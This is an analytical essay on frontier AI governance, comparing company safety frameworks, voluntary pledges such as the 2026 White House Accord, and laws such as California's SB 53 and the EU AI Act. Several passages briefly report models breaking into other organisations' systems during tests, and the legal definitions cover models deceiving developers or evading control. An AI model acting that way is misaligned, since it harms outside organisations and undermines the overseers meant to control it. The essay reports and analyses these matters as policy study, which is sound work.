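OpenAI accepted delays to a flagship product, which is better evidence for if-then commitments than anything in the documents. The episode is also hard to judge from outside. When a model reaches the Critical level, version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and its largest runs for longer, but let smaller-scale work continue under stricter controls. The company set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that the result was good enough.

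The break-in at Hugging Face, one reason for the training pause, had already exposed a gap in the framework, because the models did the damage during a test, before any decision about release. OpenAI admitted in August that it had not been monitoring every training and test run in which models used tools, and that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for three stages, starting with sandboxes for models still in research.

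### Rules for the model and rules for the customer

Safety frameworks are distinct from two other kinds of company document, model specs and usage policies. Model specs, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution, describe how a model should behave, for example when it should refuse and how it should handle conflicting instructions. Meta has promised a model spec that will cover honesty, following instructions, refusals and acceptance of being shut down, among other things. It says it will test its models against the document and publish the results. Usage policies are rules for customers, and a company can close the account of someone who breaks them.

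If a customer asks for help with a biological weapon, the usage policy forbids the request, and under the behaviour document the model should refuse it. Staff working under the safety framework have to assess what would happen if the model complied, so OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, so no degree of persuasive skill can trigger the framework's safeguards before release. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead address the risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and by watching for violations after release. Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, though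 it calls the threshold exploratory.

### The defenders' arguments, and what Anthropic found

Defenders of company frameworks argue first that the people who train a model know more about it than any legislator, and that some thresholds depend on facts only they have. For instance, Google may use information about its own progress to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. This is a good argument for letting companies write the technical detail, but a weaker one for leaving them in sole charge, since a company can reorganise its experts whenever it likes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

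Supporters also point out that a company can revise its rules quickly. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. After one version, readers noticed that a threshold about doubling the rate of AI progress could also be read as doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic corrected the wording within six weeks, which few legislatures could do. But a company can loosen a rule just as quickly. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. After missing the deadline, it extended the interval to six months, on the reasonable grounds that rushed tests are worse.

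Three further arguments come from what Anthropic calls its theory of change, which describes how it hoped the policy would influence its own conduct and that of others. In February 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of each.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was meant to be an "internal forcing function" that would make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Anthropic says this worked. It built increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard and found that it could meet the standard at reasonable cost. Nobody can know whether it would have built them anyway, but the claim is believable because people who want to launch a product tend to finish whatever the launch requires.

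Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have better safeguards. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's first framework (2023) followed after three months, but Google DeepMind's (2024) took eight. Governments were also pressing for such documents, and companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish them, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. The footnotes to version 2 of OpenAI's framework are clearer evidence that companies copy one another. In them, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing risks. Williams and Freund worry that companies will copy weaker safeguards as readily as stronger ones.

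The best-supported argument for company frameworks is that they provide a template for law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all now require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risks. Anthropic and the two GovAI writers trace these rules partly to the voluntary frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) has issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the rules. Legislators could require something that companies had already shown to be possible. People who want binding law can also use this argument, because it treats voluntary frameworks as preparation for legislation.

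Anthropic had much less success with its other aims. It had expected to apply the safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, then use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity".

The main example is biology, where Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions about biology. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

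In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

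Anthropic says that when in doubt, it has applied the safeguards. That protects the public about as well as a clear result would, but it gives other companies and governments little reason to follow. It also requires the company to be able to afford the safeguards. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy created a perverse incentive, because declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. Anthropic erred on the side of caution over ASL-3, where the safeguards were feasible. It is much less certain that it would have done the same at a level that meant stopping work.

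Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time models reached the higher levels. In February it found that safety discussions had made little progress at the US federal level, where priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the planned safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which concluded that protecting weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet by defining them loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It rewrote the policy instead, and version 3 no longer contains the promise to pause.

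## The case for voluntary pledges to governments

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody else was party to it. A company that joins its rivals in making the same promise to a government has more to explain if it backs out. Supporters of such pledges also argue that companies can agree on one within weeks, that it can cover firms in countries that would never accept one another's laws, and that it can lead to firmer obligations.

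### The main pledges since 2023

| Pledge | Signers | Main promises | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies at first, 16 a year later | Testing, security, labels on AI-generated content, public reports | Outsiders can read the reports |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | None; governments issued it for companies to follow | 11 actions, including risk assessment before release | Companies may answer a public questionnaire |
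| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 later | A published safety framework with thresholds | Outsiders can read the frameworks |
| White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse, September 2024 | 6 organisations | Cleaner training data, repeated testing | No named checker |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Safety teams, red-teaming, data security, transparency | No independent checker |
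| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 companies | Four layers of internal and external control | An auditor that each company hires |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | Shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

The White House commitments of 2023 cover the most ground. Each company promised to:

1. red-team its models, using testers from inside and outside the company;
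2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from intruders and disloyal staff;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks;
6. publish reports on what its models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
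8. build AI that helps with large problems such as disease and climate change.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Nine more companies, including Nvidia and Apple, had joined by July 2024. Promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company could release a slightly weaker model without testing it. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

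The G7, a group of seven large economies, addressed its code of conduct to any organisation that develops advanced AI, and nobody signed it. Companies could be compared only from February 2025, when the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, opened a reporting scheme. Organisations answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare OpenAI's answers with Google's, but both are self-reported.

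The Seoul commitments are the strictest on paper. Signers promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company chooses its own threshold, but all promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that threshold.

A pledge on a single harm can be more concrete. In the 2024 pledge on image-based sexual abuse, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models repeatedly for such output and, where appropriate, to remove nude images from their training data. They and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages for others to use, also promised to source data responsibly. But a voluntary pledge does not bind companies that don't sign it. xAI did not sign, and little more than a year later its chatbot Grok produced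 large numbers of sexualized images.

In China, an industry alliance with close ties to the government organised the 2024 commitments, whose signers included Alibaba and DeepSeek. The promises look much like Western ones, but China already had binding rules for public generative AI services. Unlike the American pledges, which are used in place of law, the Chinese pledge adds to it.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the newest of these pledges. France, Canada and four other countries signed it on November 9, 2026, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join. On September 21, over 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had issued a tougher text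 asking for compulsory tests and independent reviews of leading models. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that France did not sign that text, and neither did the United States, Britain, China or Russia.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The American response came eight days later. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces it to a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support.

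Six executives signed the Accord with President Trump on September 29: Zuckerberg, Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The text runs to fewer than 400 words. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

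1. The company runs internal controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as they should, both in training and after release. The controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment of the controls.
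4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Large banks arrange their risk controls in a similar way, but government supervisors inspect them. Under the Accord, the people in the second and third layers check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. In the case of the researcher whose managers released a model after a failed safety test, an auditor could find that the controls had worked as intended if the company's rules let managers accept that risk. The Accord would help the researcher more if the managers had hidden the test result, because an auditor or a board member might then discover it.

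The signers also agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards and best practices. On legislation, the text states only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The companies commit to the four layers whether or not a law requires them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him calling it "almost like a constitution", though courts usually enforce constitutions. Trump suggested a board of about ten people to oversee the industry, and within a week he had named a task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

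### The deadlines, and who can enforce them

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced some after the task force met with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

By December 31, 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.

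By January 31, 2027, each company is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The dates make the Accord easier to check, since people can ask whether a company has an auditor on January 1. But the firmest dates are for the easiest tasks. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses the word "aim", so a company whose board committee has not met by the end of January can still say that it aimed to. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The announced dates also include no deadline for companies to fix the faults that an auditor finds, or for the signers to agree on their shared standards.

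The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" The Accord has no mechanism for holding a company liable, so enforcement depends on what officials can do with other powers.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and runs the working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies warn the government of break-ins, jailbreaks and similar incidents. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force's leaders told companies in October that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, but did not name a penalty.

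The task force also cannot find one in the June 2026 executive order that set up the government's voluntary reviews of frontier models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

The most plausible enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Four days after the first White House commitments, a law firm's article, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), argued that the FTC could enforce them, because a company that breaks a public promise may have misled its customers. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the FTC's chairman is one of the task force's leaders, so one of the people overseeing the Accord also heads an agency with its own powers.

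This route works best for precise promises. A company that falsely announced hiring an auditor would be taking a real legal risk, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's internal controls were not "robust". For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order against the company, and fines follow only if the company breaks the order. The agency would also have to choose to bring the case, while the president it serves under has praised the signers for "tremendous self-policing".

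Voluntary pledges carry no penalty, so much depends on whether officials are willing to embarrass a company that breaks one. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not show that OpenAI will get lenient treatment, but there would be less reason to suspect it if a regulator with statutory duties oversaw the company.

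### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The Accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments but more specific about how a company should organise itself. The 2023 text covered what companies would test and publish at length, but included little about who inside the company would be accountable for it. The Accord drops the commitments on watermarks, bias, privacy and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. It also drops the promise to publish reports on new models, and none of its four layers requires a company to publish anything. But it covers training as well as release, which matters after a year in which models broke into other companies' systems during tests.

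Monitoring has improved the most. In 2023 nobody was assigned to monitor the signers, so outside researchers scored them from public documents. The Accord assigns this work to an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, and officials now meet the companies about progress. But each company picks its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The public can check less of the Accord for itself than it could of the 2023 promises, and has to trust people who have seen evidence that may never be made public.

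Breaching either document has much the same consequences for its signers: bad press, official displeasure and perhaps action by the FTC. Barbry thinks that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" when calls for regulation are growing, because a government can point to a broken promise when it makes the case for a law. The threat of a law was more believable in 2023, when the White House was openly preparing an executive order and planned to seek legislation. On the day of the Accord, by contrast, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

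The companies are as free to change the terms as they were in 2023, and they can leave either pledge without legal consequences. The earlier signers at least said that regulation would end their promise. The signers of the Accord plan to update the standards among themselves as models improve, which is sensible for technical detail but also lets them decide how demanding the standards will be.

Membership has shrunk as well. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026. The only new member is xAI, which the December announcement lists as SpaceX because xAI is now part of that company.

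### The supporters' case

The Accord is strong evidence that pledges are quick to make. It took about a week from the first conversation to the signatures, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and some of its duties started later. Some of the Accord's speed came from leaving out dates, though, and the companies and the White House needed another nine weeks to agree on the first ones. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. That made it easier to agree quickly.

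The Seoul pledge gives stronger support than the Washington one to the argument that pledges can cover companies across borders. Its signers included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the main American companies. No single legislature could have bound them all. The field has since divided, with only American signers on the Accord and the two countries that produce most frontier models missing from the Paris Call. Pledges can easily include companies from different countries, but only while those countries' governments want them to sign.

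Some supporters care most about room to experiment. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in making models safe. He has a point about methods, because nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model, and a law that fixed one method today might have to change within a year. But a law could require companies to conduct an audit and leave the method open, as co-regulation does. The US vice president, JD Vance, goes further. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

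Huang's defence rests on commercial interest. "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," he said at the White House. "Safety is how trust is earned." If customers avoid companies they don't trust, companies have a reason to keep their promises even when nobody can fine them. Public trust is low. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But customers can only punish failures they hear about, and a frontier model's worst faults may show up in a test that the company never publishes. Huang's argument is much stronger if the auditors publish what they find. The argument also leaves out people who aren't customers, such as those whose photographs Grok altered.

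David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, made the largest claim for the Accord. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and called the lunch "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference on the postwar economy. The Accord compares poorly with that conference. Delegates from 44 countries left Bretton Woods with plans for the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and their governments then accepted formal obligations as members. The Accord has six corporate signers and has so far consisted of a series of meetings.

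Other signers claimed less. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei, who had been asking for a slowdown in AI development, also called it "a start" and added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes him speaking more warmly the same day, saying that if the companies worked with the president, "we can win safely". Musk said that the executives had in effect agreed to "grading each other's homework". That isn't quite right, since the auditors are supposed to be independent, but the signers will help write the standards used to judge their own companies. OpenAI had already called for mandatory evaluation in response to the June executive order, and the law firm Haug Partners quotes its statement that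 "the world needs more than voluntary commitments".

For both Zuckerberg and Amodei, the value of the Accord depends on what comes next. According to the stepping-stone argument, a pledge gets companies used to a practice, shows they can afford it and gives legislators wording to copy. Once every company has an auditor, a law requiring auditors costs them little, and they have less reason to fight it. The Seoul commitments fit this account fairly well, since California and the EU later required the kind of safety framework the signers had promised to publish.

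The record in Washington is worse. The first White House commitments led to a binding rule three months later, in October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Congress never put that duty into a statute, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden issued it.

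The Accord could still do better, because it has the backing of a president whose party is usually wary of regulation and Congress might be able to use the auditors' first findings. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to recommend how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

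## The case for binding law

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, one of the executives who had signed the Accord, wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The case for law would hold even if every company meant well and none defected.

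### Why good intentions fall short

A developer keeps the revenue from a model, while much of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the company. The women whose photographs Grok altered did not have to be xAI's customers, and the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had no part in its tests. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $50 million and prevent $500 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear $20 million in lawsuits and lost business. The safeguard is worth having, but a company that looks only at its own accounts will not pay for it. Economists call the other $480 million an externality. Lawsuits can shift some of that cost back to the company, but only after the harm has happened, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

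A company also cannot judge its own case impartially. Anthropic admitted that its old policy rewarded it for deciding that a model had not crossed a dangerous threshold. Drug companies face the same temptation when they run their own trials, but a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale.

A company can change its own voluntary commitment without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic gave serious reasons for dropping its promise to pause, but nobody outside the company had to accept them. Legislatures weaken laws too, but they have to do it by a recorded vote.

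Finally, the public has had no say. A few companies are deciding how much risk of a mass-casualty attack is acceptable in return for faster progress, and most of the people exposed to that risk have never heard of a capability threshold. This is the hardest argument for a company to answer, because even if it behaved perfectly, its executives would have no mandate from the public, whereas voters can at least remove legislators. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters in the November midterm elections had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI".

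### California's SB 53, clause by clause

California's legislators gave a narrower reason for acting. In the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they credited the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said that it turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law so that all of them would compete on equal terms. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

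The law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller developers must still report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

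A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
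- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law therefore does not cover deepfakes, bias or false information. On a plain reading, it also does not cover a model that helps a human hacker, because the clause on cyberattacks applies only to what the model does without meaningful supervision.

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, for instance, but need not hire any. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

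With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

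A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed. The only other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must materially raise catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody has reported injuries from the break-ins of 2026, so a company could reasonably argue that it did not have to report a similar break-in.

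The law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law, they may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

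These protections would help the researcher whose managers released a model after a failed safety test much more than the AAAI code would. But that test was about help with a cyberattack, which probably falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, so the researcher would do better to show instead that the managers broke the law by ignoring the company's own framework.

### When a company's own words bind it

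California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue.

A company's safety framework might say, "We will not release a model that fails this test until we have added these safeguards." Before 2026, managers who ignored that commitment risked bad press and unhappy staff. Now the Attorney General can take the company to court for breaking it, without having to prove that the model hurt anyone. If the framework said instead, "We will consider the results of this test before release," the managers could comply by discussing the results and then releasing the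 model anyway. Enforcement therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones. A company that wanted to drop a pause commitment altogether, as Anthropic did, would only have to publish the change and justify it.

SB 53 creates no new liability for the harm a model causes, as Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, a note for the law firm Skadden. They add that a published framework may be subject to other California laws, such as the one on false advertising. The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that can owe them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest such company and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion.

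### What California gave up

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener, SB 1047, in September 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For a first violation that caused harm, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53.

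Kumayama and colleagues write that Newsom found the bill too burdensome for developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, other critics thought the bill's threshold would become outdated, so it would cover routine work but miss smaller models that more efficient training had made dangerous.

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group under the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, proposes an approach called "trust but verify" without endorsing a particular bill. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law would let them design their own safeguards. In return, they would have to disclose what they do, and public bodies would get the means to check it.

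SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The Attorney General may not learn of a violation until a whistleblower comes forward or a company's published documents contradict one another. The annual audit proposed in SB 1047 would have helped, but that bill did not become law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, and traded away provisions on safety and liability.

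### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost much of its force in the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. *The new frontier*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the resulting match with California's SB 53 a "Sacramento Effect", after the state's capital.

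The amended act takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office, and limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the act exempts universities doing research and applies only to models that someone develops or operates at least partly in New York. The New York requirement may protect the act in court, because the US Constitution restricts how far one state can regulate business in other states.

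Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Every year an outside auditor will check whether a company does what it promised in its framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The law takes effect in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later.

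A company that operates in California, New York and Illinois can probably write one framework for all three. The states' laws share a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as an apparently coordinated set, in which California contributes transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois an audit requirement.

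### The European Union, China and South Korea

The EU's AI Act covers more models and allows much larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", broadly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold because of what they can do. This addresses one of the complaints about SB 1047.

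All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, its provider must also red-team it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A company can break these rules by leaving a risk too high, whereas under SB 53 it mainly has to disclose its approach and stick to it.

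The details are in a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies, researchers and campaign groups. It appeared in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that follow the safety chapter must:

- always consider four risks, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control;
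- send a safety framework to the Commission's AI Office, and a report on each model before release;
- bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified;
- make a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Signing the Code is optional. Signers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show compliance another way.

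Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. California's Attorney General would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach a similar total.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
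|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025 for general-purpose models; fines from August 2026 |
| Calculations in training | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, or the Commission designates the model |
| Central duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
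| Who checks | Attorney General | Oversight office and Attorney General | Independent auditor, every year | The Commission's AI Office |

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) attributes such differences to each place's culture, politics and economy. China's rules fit that description. Since August 2023, anyone offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to keep its output within the state's limits on speech, and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules are binding, but they do not give the public a say. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires labels on AI-generated content, extra care in sensitive uses such as healthcare, and risk management for models trained with the most computing power. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000,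 and the government has promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year.

### Congress and the fight over state laws

Congress has passed no comparable law, but some members have repeatedly tried to override the states' laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December President Trump warned the states not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly regulating it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

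A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation makes a good argument for preemption. A farmer can build separate pens for pigs that will be sold in California, but a developer cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state, so one state's training rules affect everyone. The argument would be decisive if states required incompatible training methods. So far, their frontier laws mostly require documents, and the required documents are nearly the same from state to state.

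In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require audits of frontier developers twice a year, more often than Illinois does. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

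Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have called for legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

### Amodei's plan

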